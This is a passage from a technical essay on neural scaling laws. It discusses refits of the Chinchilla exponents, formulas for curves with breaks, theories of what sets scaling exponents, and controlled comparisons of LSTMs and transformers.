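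This weakens the numbers in Ord's argument. His 20th power comes from the fit without a floor, which describes the whole loss. For the part of the loss above the floor, the Chinchilla exponents give roughly a 6th power, so halving that part takes 50 to 90 times the compute instead of a million. A 6th power is still well above the third power that Ord treats as the usual limit for tractable problems. The Chinchilla exponent isn't universal either. Porian and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.1 with well-tuned models and a floor, and Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and similar text. The Chinchilla researchers used a different tokenizer and different text, so their exponent can't be compared directly with these two.

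Even for the Chinchilla data, the exponents changed when other people repeated the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts, then refitted the same five parameters. The floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82 and the data exponent β from 0.285 to 0.366. The higher β, together with a small change in α, raises the compute exponent from 0.155 to 0.178, so a higher floor again came with a steeper slope.

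The original search stopped too early because the researchers averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule. Rounding β to 0.28 in the published text made the fit even worse. The early stop also explains why the paper gave such a narrow range for the model-size exponent from this fit, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and the paper probably had fewer than 500. Their own fit implies around 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 70 for the original fit. The lower figure agrees with the paper's two other methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

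The exponents also explain why switching to Chinchilla's advice saves proportionally more compute at large budgets. In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, data grows only as C^0.27 under the older advice, so the part of the loss due to limited data shrinks as C^(−0.28 × 0.27), or C^(−0.076). Under the newer advice, this part and the part due to limited model size both shrink as C^(−0.154). Once the data part dominates, the older recipe has about half the slope, and the gain from switching grows roughly as the square root of compute. At such budgets, the switch would pass a slope test for a fundamental advance, even though it changes only the split between parameters and data.

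The size of the gain depends on what developers would otherwise have done. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a gain of 1.75 times at GPT-2's scale and 4 times at PaLM's. The formula from Gundlach and colleagues gives about 26 times at PaLM's compute budget. One reason for the gap is that this formula assumes developers followed the older rule exactly, which would have led to a model with 2.3 trillion parameters. PaLM had 540 billion, and applying the Chinchilla formula to its actual size and data gives a gain of just under 4 times.

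### Curves with more than one slope

So far the assumption has been that a single power law holds across the whole range, apart from the floor. Learning curves often have an early part that follows no power law at all. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, describe three stages. At first the model does little better than guessing, then it improves quickly, and only after that does its reducible loss follow a power law. They propose a formula that covers all three:

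(L − E)/(L₀ − L)^s = A·x^(−γ)

Here x is the amount of data or another resource, L₀ is the loss from random guessing, and s is an extra number to fit. With s = 0, this is the ordinary law with a floor. In a toy problem whose true floor was known, the ordinary law was accurate only when fitted without the results from small amounts of data, while the new formula worked in every case shown.

With s = 1, the curve is S-shaped when x is on a logarithmic axis. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted this shape to reinforcement learning in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They measured the share of problems a model solves, so their curve rises towards a ceiling instead of falling towards a floor:

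R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. A method can improve any of the last three. Halving C_mid, with the others fixed, halves the compute needed to reach any given score. Raising B is the closest equivalent to improving the slope. Raising R_max lets the model reach scores that the old method would not reach with any amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues found that recipes differed in their ceilings, but that many common design choices mainly affected how efficiently a model approached its ceiling.

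These curves can cross too. Suppose two methods start from zero with B = 1. Method X has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of that after 1,000 hours of chip time. Method Y has a ceiling of 70% and reaches half of that after 2,000 hours. At 1,000 hours, X solves 30% of the problems and Y solves 23%. They solve the same share at 5,000 hours, and by 50,000 hours Y leads by 67% to 59%.

Other curves follow one power law up to some point and a different one after it. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula for this. With a single break, it is

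L(x) = E + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Well below the break at d, the last factor is close to 1 and the slope is c₀. Well above it, the slope is c₀ + c₁. The parameter f sets how gradual the change is, and each further break adds another such factor. Because c₁ can be negative, the formula can also describe a loss that rises for a while before falling again. Caballero and colleagues fitted it to results in vision and language and to abilities that improve abruptly, such as arithmetic. But one break doubles the number of parameters from the ordinary law's three to six, and runs far below a sharp break provide almost no information about it.

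Breaks can make a temporary difference in slope look permanent. Suppose two methods perform equally well up to 10^18 FLOPs, where the new method's slope changes sharply from 0.05 to 0.10. The old method's slope makes the same change at 10^21 FLOPs. A comparison between the two breaks would correctly show that the new method has twice the slope in that range. By 10^21 FLOPs, the new method can match the old one with about 1/32 of the compute. That ratio then stays constant because the lines are parallel.

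### Testing a fit on larger runs

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it predicts larger runs left out of the fit. In their main example, they trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and measured its error rate on a standard recognition test. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 nearly coincided on the resulting data points. An exponent of 0.24 fit those points best, but 0.40 best predicted the error rate at one to two billion examples.

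They then compared their formula with three older ones on 92 tasks. Theirs gave the best prediction in more than 70% of the 72 image tasks. In language modelling it did about as well as the ordinary law with a floor, as expected if those curves had already reached the power-law stage. The law without a floor had errors there roughly 10 to 50 times those of the best formula. The choice of formula also changed the exponents, which on the language data were near one third for the ordinary law with a floor and much smaller for the law without one.

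The researchers fitted each curve on the lower half of its range and tested it on the upper half, so they extrapolated by at most a factor of two. The problem they identified still occurs, however. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a new one on a set of training runs called Farseer. The two have almost the same R², 0.995 and 0.998, but for models larger than those in the fit, the Chinchilla formula's error is about three times the new formula's. At the farthest test points the two errors are nearly equal, so a formula that predicts better in one direction may have no advantage in another.

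Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much scaling curves can differ while fitting the same data about equally well. They took four published sets of training runs, applied the standard search to each, and looked for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. They then extended these fits to 300 times the largest training budget. There, the compute needed for a given loss differed between the highest and lowest curves by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Part of this difference arose because the search had missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But when they considered only fits within 1% of the best on an artificial data set, two fits still differed by a factor of about 75.

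Such ranges come from the most extreme fits that the data allow, and most acceptable fits will agree more closely. Two methods trained on the same text may also share some of the error, as when the floor is wrong for both. Even so, a claim that one method's curve is steeper than another's should hold for all the fits that are nearly as good as the best one, and a single pair of exponents can't show that.

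### What a credible slope claim needs

The runs should cover several orders of magnitude in compute. If two methods have exponents of 0.050 and 0.055, each tenfold increase in compute changes the ratio of their reducible losses by only 1.2%, and four such increases change it by less than 5%. Researchers should also repeat some runs with different random starting values, because if the results scatter by 1%, a comparison over a single tenfold range can't detect a 1.2% difference.

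They should tune each method separately and at every scale, especially the smallest. This is expensive. Porian and colleagues used about 2×10^20 FLOPs to find good settings, more than the 1.5×10^20 they needed for one of the scaling experiments that used them. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might change their own comparison, because few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs. (Poor tuning can also hide a slope gain.)

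Researchers should state the floor they used, why they chose it, and what exponents other plausible floors would give. They should also report how much compute each method needed to reach each of several losses, since this shows whether the gain grows within the measured range without assuming a floor.

Finally, researchers should fix both fits before training a larger model with each method. Porian and colleagues did this for one method, using about three times the largest compute budget in their main experiments, and the loss matched the predicted trend. A test of that size can expose a badly wrong fit, but it is too small to distinguish similar slopes. If the two methods have exponents of 0.050 and 0.055, tripling the compute changes the ratio of their reducible losses by about half a percent. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.10, the ratio changes by nearly 6%, which a few repeated runs could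 detect.

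## What theory says sets the exponent

Several theories derive scaling exponents from properties of the data, the network or the training process. Fitting a slope well doesn't explain its value or show whether a better method could change it. If one of these theories is right, researchers could use it to work out what a new method would have to change to alter the slope.

Most theories give separate exponents for model size (α) and data (β), which combine, as in the Chinchilla law, into the compute exponent γ = αβ/(α + β). If α and β start out equal, an invention that raises only one of them can at most double γ, because the other becomes the bottleneck.

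### Theories in which the data fix the slope

A network converts each input into a long list of numbers. Those numbers could vary in thousands of independent ways, but many researchers believe that far fewer matter for the task, so the inputs lie on a surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension d. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a larger network uses its extra parameters to divide this manifold into smaller regions. It takes about s^(−d) regions of width s to cover the manifold, so N parameters allow a width of about N^(−1/d). If the network fits a straight-line approximation within each region, its error there is proportional to s². The loss goes as the square of the error, or s⁴, which gives

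L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which would put d at about 53. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 10,000 (2^(53/4)) times as many parameters. A network that captured the same text in 40 dimensions would have an exponent of 0.10 and need only about 1,000 times as many. In this theory, an architecture can change the slope only by changing d. Sharma and Kaplan expected the best architectures to have the smallest d, but they thought most improvements barely change it, since different designs tend to have similar exponents on the same data.

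The formula did well in experiments with a known answer, where networks learned to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. With d estimated from the distances between neighbouring points inside the trained networks, 4/d closely matched the measured exponents. The formula did poorly on language. The measured dimension for a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 was at least 90, instead of the 53 that the formula implies. This doesn't contradict the theory, which requires only that the exponent be at least 4/d, but it leaves the exponent of a language model unexplained. The dimension estimates are also less reliable above about 20.

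*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the smooth surface with a list of separate skills and facts, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the kth quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(1+a)). Once a model has learned the first n, its reducible loss comes from the predictions that the remaining quanta would improve, and adding up their shares gives a loss proportional to n^(−a). If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the size exponent is a. If a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn each quantum, rare ones require more data. Then n grows only as D^(1/(1+a)), and the data exponent is a/(1+a).

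An architecture that stores each skill in half the parameters, or learns it from half as many examples, changes only the coefficient. The slope depends on how quickly the skills' usefulness declines along the list, which is a property of the text.

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task from 500 small puzzles whose frequencies follow such a law with a = 0.4. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, yet the average loss fell smoothly and at roughly the predicted rates. The evidence from language is much weaker. As a stand-in for skills, the team grouped 10,000 predictions of a small language model by the parameter changes each would cause in training. The group sizes declined with an exponent of about 1.24. Under the theory, this exponent should be 1.083, given the size exponent of 0.083 that they measured for Pythia, a family of openly published language models.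 They put the uncertainty in the 1.24 figure at 0.2 or more, so the groups are compatible with size exponents from about 0.04 to 0.44 and hardly test the theory. They also say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) suggests that the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters at each training step, can affect the exponent. In its "Domino" model, adaptive optimisers, which rescale the adjustments, let a network learn skills at a steady pace instead of slowing down as the skills get rarer. This raises the exponent for training steps from a/(1+a) to a. If a is 0.4, the exponent rises from 0.29 to 0.40. If a is 0.083, as measured for Pythia, it rises only from 0.077 to 0.083, which would be very hard to detect. The paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

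Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and predicted the data exponent from measurements of the text. Their idea is that more training data lets a model make use of words further back. The statistical relation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−c). In a sample of D tokens, the random noise in any estimate of that relation is about D^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect the relation only up to the distance where the two are equal, which grows as D^(1/(2c)). A longer context also makes the next token less uncertain, and the uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−h). Combining the two gives

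L − E ∝ D^(−h/(2c))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by AI models, the researchers measured h = 0.325 and c = 0.88. These values imply that ten times as much training text extends the usable context 3.7-fold and removes 35% of the reducible loss, an exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Small transformers trained on each collection followed these slopes closely, although the researchers had not fitted the formula to the learning curves. They had to use trained models to estimate h because counting every possible context is infeasible, but several architectures gave consistent values.

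The formula contains no property of the network, but it holds only if the model quickly learns to exploit the context within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks and older statistical methods to fail this condition and have worse exponents. Many deep architectures may meet it. These would form what physicists call a universality class, a group of systems that share exponents but differ in their details and coefficients. A new architecture within the class could shift the curve but not change its slope.

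They do not rule out a better class. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, can do better than transformers on an artificial hierarchical language. It is also unclear how far their result extends, because the usable context in their experiments was a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

### Changing the data to change the slope

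If the data determines the slope, a developer might improve it by choosing the data better. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) showed that data pruning, which ranks examples by a score and discards the least useful, could in theory make the error fall faster than a power law. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, each halving of the error takes four times as many examples. With a good enough score, the error could instead fall exponentially, so that each halving takes the same number of additional examples. They tested this on three image datasets with ResNets, a standard design for image recognition, and found that the error did fall faster than a power law.

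The result depends on having a good score for ranking examples. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example and keep the best are unsuitable when only a small part of the data remains, which is where the theory predicts the largest gains. When these methods keep 30% or less of the examples, performance drops sharply and the error no longer falls much as the sample grows. The paper concludes that score-based pruning can't beat the power law, which doesn't rule out that some other way of selecting data could.

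The improved law also counts only the examples kept after pruning, but someone still has to collect and rank the rest. For text, the quantization model implies that if each example teaches one skill and each skill takes a fixed number of examples, even perfect selection would only raise the data exponent from a/(1+a) to a, and the loss would still follow a power law. In practice, filtering text can hurt performance at large budgets, as in the study that Forethought cited.

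### Exponents that no text or ordinary invention changes

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents of current language models don't come from power laws in the data. They attribute them to mechanisms that all these models share, and divide the reducible loss into three parts:

- **Training time.** A function called softmax turns the network's final scores into probabilities. When one answer is nearly certain, the adjustments shrink as the model approaches it, and this part of the loss falls as τ^(−1/3), where τ is the number of training steps weighted by the learning rate. Each time it halves, it falls 16 times more slowly.
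- **Width.** The width m is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. A model has to represent more features than that, so they overlap and interfere with one another, which adds a loss proportional to 1/m.
- **Depth.** The ℓ layers of a transformer mostly do similar work, and their errors partly cancel. Averaging ℓ independent errors divides their mean square by ℓ, so this part falls as 1/ℓ.

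Together these give

L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

A large transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters, the sum of the width and depth terms is smallest at the constant ratio m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), so both terms fall as N^(−1/3). If a model sees each token once and the training settings stay the same, τ is proportional to D, and the training term falls as D^(−1/3). With α = β = 1/3, the compute exponent is γ = 1/6, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^6 = 64 times the compute. The best model size and amount of data both grow as C^(1/2), as the Chinchilla paper found.

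Liu and Gore mostly fixed the exponents at these values and fitted only the coefficients. As a check, they also fitted the exponents to results from the Pythia models, the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the Farseer runs.

| Models | What the exponent describes | Predicted | Fitted freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (four models) | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla (235 runs) | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
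| Chinchilla (235 runs) | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla (235 runs) | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer (324 runs) | Model size | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer (324 runs) | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

This is close agreement for a theory with no adjustable exponents, but the Chinchilla width exponent and the Farseer size exponent are two to three standard errors from the predicted values. The Farseer discrepancy hardly matters in practice, since the fitted exponents imply a γ of 0.161 instead of 0.167. The Farseer results are also evidence against the simplest quantization model, which predicts a data exponent of 0.23 from a size exponent of 0.30.

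However, the fits leave out 10 Chinchilla runs and 80 Farseer runs because the theory applies only to well-trained models, and the choice of cutoff can affect the exponents. Liu and Gore also found that the lowest loss at each compute budget fell as C^(−1/6), but the curves they used to find those lowest points already assumed exponents of one third. The biggest limitation is that all three sets contain ordinary transformers, so we can't tell from their agreement whether a different kind of network would have the same slope.

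On this view, most inventions change coefficients. Liu and Gore cite Muon, a recent optimiser that appears to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same. They expect the same of mixture-of-experts models and of looped transformers, which reuse layers, provided the three mechanisms still operate. The growing transformer that Chen and colleagues tested looks like a counterexample, because its compute advantage increased with scale.

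A deeper invention would remove one of the mechanisms and move models to another universality class. In a simplified network, the depth term in the loss could fall as 1/ℓ³ if the layers acted as successive steps of one smooth process instead of repeating similar work. Minimising the loss with that term gives a size exponent of 3/7, which raises the compute exponent from 0.167 to 0.188. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 40 times the compute instead of 64. The gain is modest even though the depth exponent triples, because width and training time still limit the model.

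Liu and Gore present all this in a position paper, where they call universality a hypothesis that needs more verification but argue that its consequences are worth exploring in the meantime. The three mechanisms come from their earlier papers with colleagues. They concede that Pythia covers too narrow a range of sizes to test width and depth conclusively, and that τ is proportional to D only under ideal conditions, since developers adjust the learning rate and batch size for longer runs. They also mention preliminary evidence that other universality classes exist.

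### Theories in which the learner matters

Even before training, a network contains features, the patterns its units respond to. In "lazy" training, these features stay fixed and the network only learns how to combine them. In "rich" training, also called feature learning, the features change too. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a simplified model that can train in either way.

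The benefit of feature learning depends on how well the initial features suit the task. Suppose the loss of a very large lazy network falls with training time as t^(−s). On easy tasks, where s is above 1, feature learning improves only the coefficient. On hard tasks, where s is below 1, it raises the exponent from s to 2s/(1+s). This happens because the features needed for a hard task keep getting stronger during training, so the network takes much less time to learn patterns that it initially represented only weakly.

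The table applies their formulas to four levels of difficulty. The compute exponents assume that the strength of the initial features falls as the inverse square of their rank.

| s | Time exponent, lazy | Time exponent, rich | Compute exponent, lazy | Compute exponent, rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (very hard) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.067 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 (hard) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 (slightly hard) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
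| 1.2 (easy) | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Feature learning nearly doubles the time exponent, but only on the hardest tasks. The compute exponent increases less because the exponent for model size doesn't improve.

Bordelon and colleagues then trained real networks to reproduce functions on a circle, and the predicted slopes fit well. Changing the activation function, the rule each unit applies to its input, changed the exponent for the same target, so a designer can alter the slope in this setting. The predictions also held for images of handwritten digits, but on a large set of small photographs the loss eventually fell faster than predicted. None of these networks were language models, which use a different loss and a more complex optimiser than the theory assumes. Language models also already learn features, so any gain from feature learning is already part of their slope.

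Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, asks when two learners should have the same slope on the same task. In his main model, a target consists of separate components, the importance of the jth component falls as j^(−b), and a learner with N slots acquires N components. If it acquires them in order of importance, the loss falls with an exponent of b − 1. This is the quantization model again, with b = 1 + a. A learner that skips important components may do worse. If the number of components ranked above the first one it skips grows as N^ρ, the exponent lies between ρ(b − 1) and the smaller of b − 1 and ρb. With b = 1.6 and ρ = 0.25, the exponent is between 0.15 and 0.40, whereas a learner that skipped nothing would reach 0.60.

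In this model, the data limit how steep the slope can be, and the learner determines how close it gets to that limit. An invention steepens the curve only if earlier methods learned components in a poor order. Wang lists four ways a change of method can affect scaling. Architecture can change what a network can represent or the resources it needs to do so. Training can change the order in which the network learns. A new method can also change how much learned features interfere with one another. The resource path, meaning how data and compute grow with the model, can change the comparison itself, in which case a steeper line is not evidence of a better learner.

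The framework's most distinctive prediction is that which of two methods scales better can depend on the task. Wang cites mixed evidence on whether exponents change at all. In models that predict the forces between atoms, building in the right symmetries changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. But in a study of optimisers, extrapolations were more stable when the exponents were held fixed and only efficiency could differ. Wang proposes an experiment to test whether the better-scaling method changes with the task but has not run it, so for now the framework is mainly useful for designing comparisons.

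### Where the predictions conflict

| Theory | New architecture | New optimiser | Different text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Kaplan | Steeper if it needs fewer dimensions | No prediction | Slope changes |
| Michaud and colleagues | Shift | Shift (steeper in the Domino model) | Slope changes |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Shift, unless it leaves the class | Shift, unless it leaves the class | Slope changes |
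| Liu and Gore | Shift, unless it removes a shared mechanism | Shift | Shift |
| Bordelon and colleagues | Slope can change | No prediction for adaptive optimisers | Slope changes |
| Wang | Slope can change | Slope can change | Ranking of methods can reverse |

Most of the exact formulas, including 4/d, the quantization exponents, the feature-learning exponents and Wang's interval, come from simplified models. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) also uses a simplified model, and shows how a power law in the statistics of the data produces a power law in the loss. The loss levels off if the power law in the data ends. Only Cagnetta and colleagues and Liu and Gore derived specific numbers that agree well with language models, and both relied on observation for part of the derivation. Liu and Gore, for example, chose 1/ℓ over 1/ℓ³ because real transformers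 behave that way.

These two theories differ most clearly on whether the exponent depends on the text. Cagnetta and colleagues predict data exponents of 0.185 for one collection of text and 0.141 for another, while Liu and Gore predict one third for both. Liu and Gore suggest that the theories may describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, and the slope depends on the text. Later, its predictions become sharply peaked, and softmax determines the slope, which steepens to one third. If so, a new method can appear to have a better slope merely because its models trained past this transition and the old method's did not.

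The suggestion fits some of the earlier numbers. If the size and data exponents are about equal, Cagnetta's values imply compute exponents of 0.07 to 0.09, close to the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small transformers. The Chinchilla data give higher values, near 1/6. But those studies used different text and different loss floors, so the match may be a coincidence. A better test would be to train the same transformer on two very different collections of text until well past the early stage and check whether the slopes converge.

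Training repeatedly on the same text would be another test of these theories. In Cagnetta's theory, extra passes can't reveal relations between words that are too weak to detect in that text. Liu and Gore regard training as limited by the number of steps, so extra passes could keep lowering the loss if the text is varied enough.

Studies disagree on whether architecture changes the slope. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs and transformers scale alike and differ only by a constant factor. Sharma and Kaplan cited this finding, which fits their manifold theory, in which the data largely fix the slope. Gundlach and colleagues later fitted a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs. If that difference is real, the manifold theory can explain it only if transformers represent text in fewer dimensions than LSTMs do, which researchers could measure. Under the universality theories, the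 LSTM would belong to a different class from the transformer or be at an earlier stage of training.

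## Controlled comparisons of recurrent networks and transformers

The move from recurrent networks to transformers, which began in 2017, is the best historical case for testing whether a new design changes the slope. Few later changes to language models have replaced so much of the network, and researchers can still train both designs on the same text and compare them on the same loss measure. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. In the LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard recurrent network of the time, gates control how much of the old summary to keep, how much of the new token to add and how much to pass on. A transformer instead keeps a separate list of numbers for every token in its context. Attention compares the current token with all the earlier ones and mixes in information from the most relevant, so a word 100 tokens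 back is as easy to reach as the previous one.

### The older consensus

Most early evidence suggested that a new design only shifts the curve. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on growing shares of the available data, using about 50 years of GPU time. For each amount of data, they searched for the model size with the lowest error, then measured how fast that error fell as the data grew.

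On English words, two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks (which process each token in several steps before moving on) all had an exponent within about 1% of 0.066. On text split into single characters, the exponent was 0.094 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimiser, and 0.095 with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Two different speech recognisers both had an exponent of 0.30. The exponent depended far more on the task than on the method, and Hestness and colleagues reported that they had yet to find anything that changed it within a task. They concluded that researchers could test new architectures on small data sets, because a design that does better on small ones should keep the same relative lead on large ones. Relying on small tests in this way is safe only if the slopes are equal.

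These exponents are for data, but the slope test is about compute. The Baidu team measured how the best model size grows with the amount of data D. If it grows as D^p and compute is proportional to parameters times data, then compute grows as D^(1+p), and a data exponent of β becomes a compute exponent of β/(1+p). For the character models, p was 0.78 with SGD and 0.92 with Adam, which gives compute exponents of about 0.053 and 0.050. So although Adam had a slightly better slope in data, its slope in compute was slightly worse. The difference is small, and the team did not choose its model sizes to save compute, but equal slopes in data don't guarantee equal slopes in compute. The study included no transformers, and all its language models were recurrent.

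Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, brought the transformer into the comparison. (NMT is neural machine translation.) They trained three networks of about 300 million parameters to translate English into German, with up to 512 million pairs of sentences. One was an ordinary translation transformer, with one half for reading the source sentence and another for writing the translation. Another was a single-stack transformer like GPT. The last was a hybrid that read with a transformer and wrote with an LSTM. They fitted the curves with

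L(D) = a·(1/D + K)^p

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions and K reflects the limited size of the model. A single exponent, p = 0.285, described all three networks well. With the fitted values of a, the hybrid needs only about 8% more data than the ordinary transformer to reach the same loss, as long as data is the bottleneck.

The fitted values of K differ more. With unlimited data, the formula gives a loss of 0.87 for the ordinary transformer and 0.97 for the hybrid, so the hybrid performs worse with the same number of parameters. This would put it at a disadvantage in a comparison by compute, which depends on parameters as well as data. The study's comparison is also limited because the hybrid is half transformer and translating single sentences requires little memory of distant text. Bansal and colleagues said they did not know whether their finding would hold for very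 different architectures. The only change in their study that clearly altered the exponent was to the data. The exponent fell from about 0.28 to 0.19 when the English sentences were machine translations of the German ones.

### Signs of a different slope

Kaplan and colleagues had already found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did. Transformers kept improving as more of the passage became available, but LSTMs stopped within the first hundred tokens or so. If more training helps mainly by making more distant words useful, as Cagnetta and colleagues propose, a network that can't use distant words should fall further behind as training budgets grow. Its scaling curve would be shallower or level off early.

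In speech, Droppo and Elibol (2021) did measure different slopes, in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. They trained models on data drawn from 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands, cut into 100 frames a second, to predict ten consecutive frames starting from the current one. Reducible loss fell with compute as a power law, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, and the irreducible loss was the same for both. Halving the reducible loss would take about 64 times the compute with the LSTM and 34 times with the transformer. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over it grows about 1.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute.

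The other exponents in the same paper are a reason for caution. For fully trained transformers, Droppo and Elibol give exponents of 0.016 for model size and 0.019 for data. If the losses from limited size and limited data add up, as in the Chinchilla formula, those values imply a compute exponent below 0.01, about a twentieth of the one they measured. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because they combined size and data with a different formula, in which the loss floor is not simply added to the other terms. The comparison between architectures is safer, because both fits have the same form and the same floor. But Droppo and Elibol describe only one learning-rate schedule for all their models, and it may have suited one architecture better than the other.

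*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures on text, using over 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. It did not include an LSTM, but its results show how often rankings change with size. The table gives the loss for five of the architectures.

| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
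| Evolved Transformer (from an automated search) | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Mixture of softmaxes (a richer output layer) | 2.37 | 1.98 | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Lightweight convolutions (filters in place of attention) | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer (a cheaper approximation of attention) | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer is slightly ahead of the standard transformer at the smallest size but behind it at the largest, even though its largest version uses 12% more compute per pass through the network. Lightweight convolutions nearly match the transformer at the smallest size but hardly improve between the two largest sizes. The mixture of softmaxes has the lowest loss at every size, but its largest version uses 76% more compute per pass than the largest standard transformer, so it isn't clearly ahead at equal compute.

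Tay and colleagues fitted a slope for each architecture and found that the standard transformer generally had the best one, although other architectures performed better at particular budgets. Several transformer variants, including the Evolved Transformer, had slopes close to the standard transformer's, while the convolutional networks and the Performer scaled much worse. So changing the architecture can change the slope on the same text, at least for the worse. However, these slopes are not compute-optimal, because every model trained for the same number of steps regardless of size. The standard transformer may also have had an advantage because researchers already knew how to scale it up, whereas the team had to improvise for some of the others.

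Sanderson and colleagues used such observations to classify advances as compute-independent if their gains don't depend on scale, and compute-dependent if they help little or do harm at low compute budgets but help a great deal at high ones. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent, partly because of the speech results. Their own experiments tested smaller changes on transformers of about 50 and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps.

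| Technique | Predicted class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The supposedly scale-independent techniques lost much of their advantage in the larger model, and their combined gain fell by nearly half. Their gains therefore also depend on scale, but shrink with it rather than grow. The larger model's results are also inconsistent, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline (3.42 against 3.54), which should put its gain above 1 by the team's own definition. These runs only weakly support the classification.

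Sanderson and colleagues estimated from the translation results in the original 2017 paper that the transformer improved compute efficiency by 20 to 50 times. The strongest earlier single model they considered took 7.7×10^19 FLOPs to train, compared with 3.3×10^18 for the smaller transformer, a ratio of 23. The larger transformer took 2.3×10^19 FLOPs and did about as well as an ensemble of convolutional networks that took 1.2×10^21 in total, a ratio of 52. The upper figure overstates the gain, since combining several networks uses a lot of compute for a small improvement in accuracy. Because the two ratios use different baselines, they can't show whether the advantage grows with compute.

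### The scaling runs on text

Gundlach and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web pages, with the same tokenizer. Each run used 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no model would stop training before reaching its best balance of size and data. To tune the learning rate separately for each architecture, they tried eight rates in short runs at each of 11 widths and used the results to predict the best rate for every model size.

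The LSTM recipe came mostly from a 2017 study of carefully tuned LSTMs. The main change was removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small data set. Removing dropout lowered the loss of an LSTM with about 3.3 million parameters from 6.5 to 5.9.

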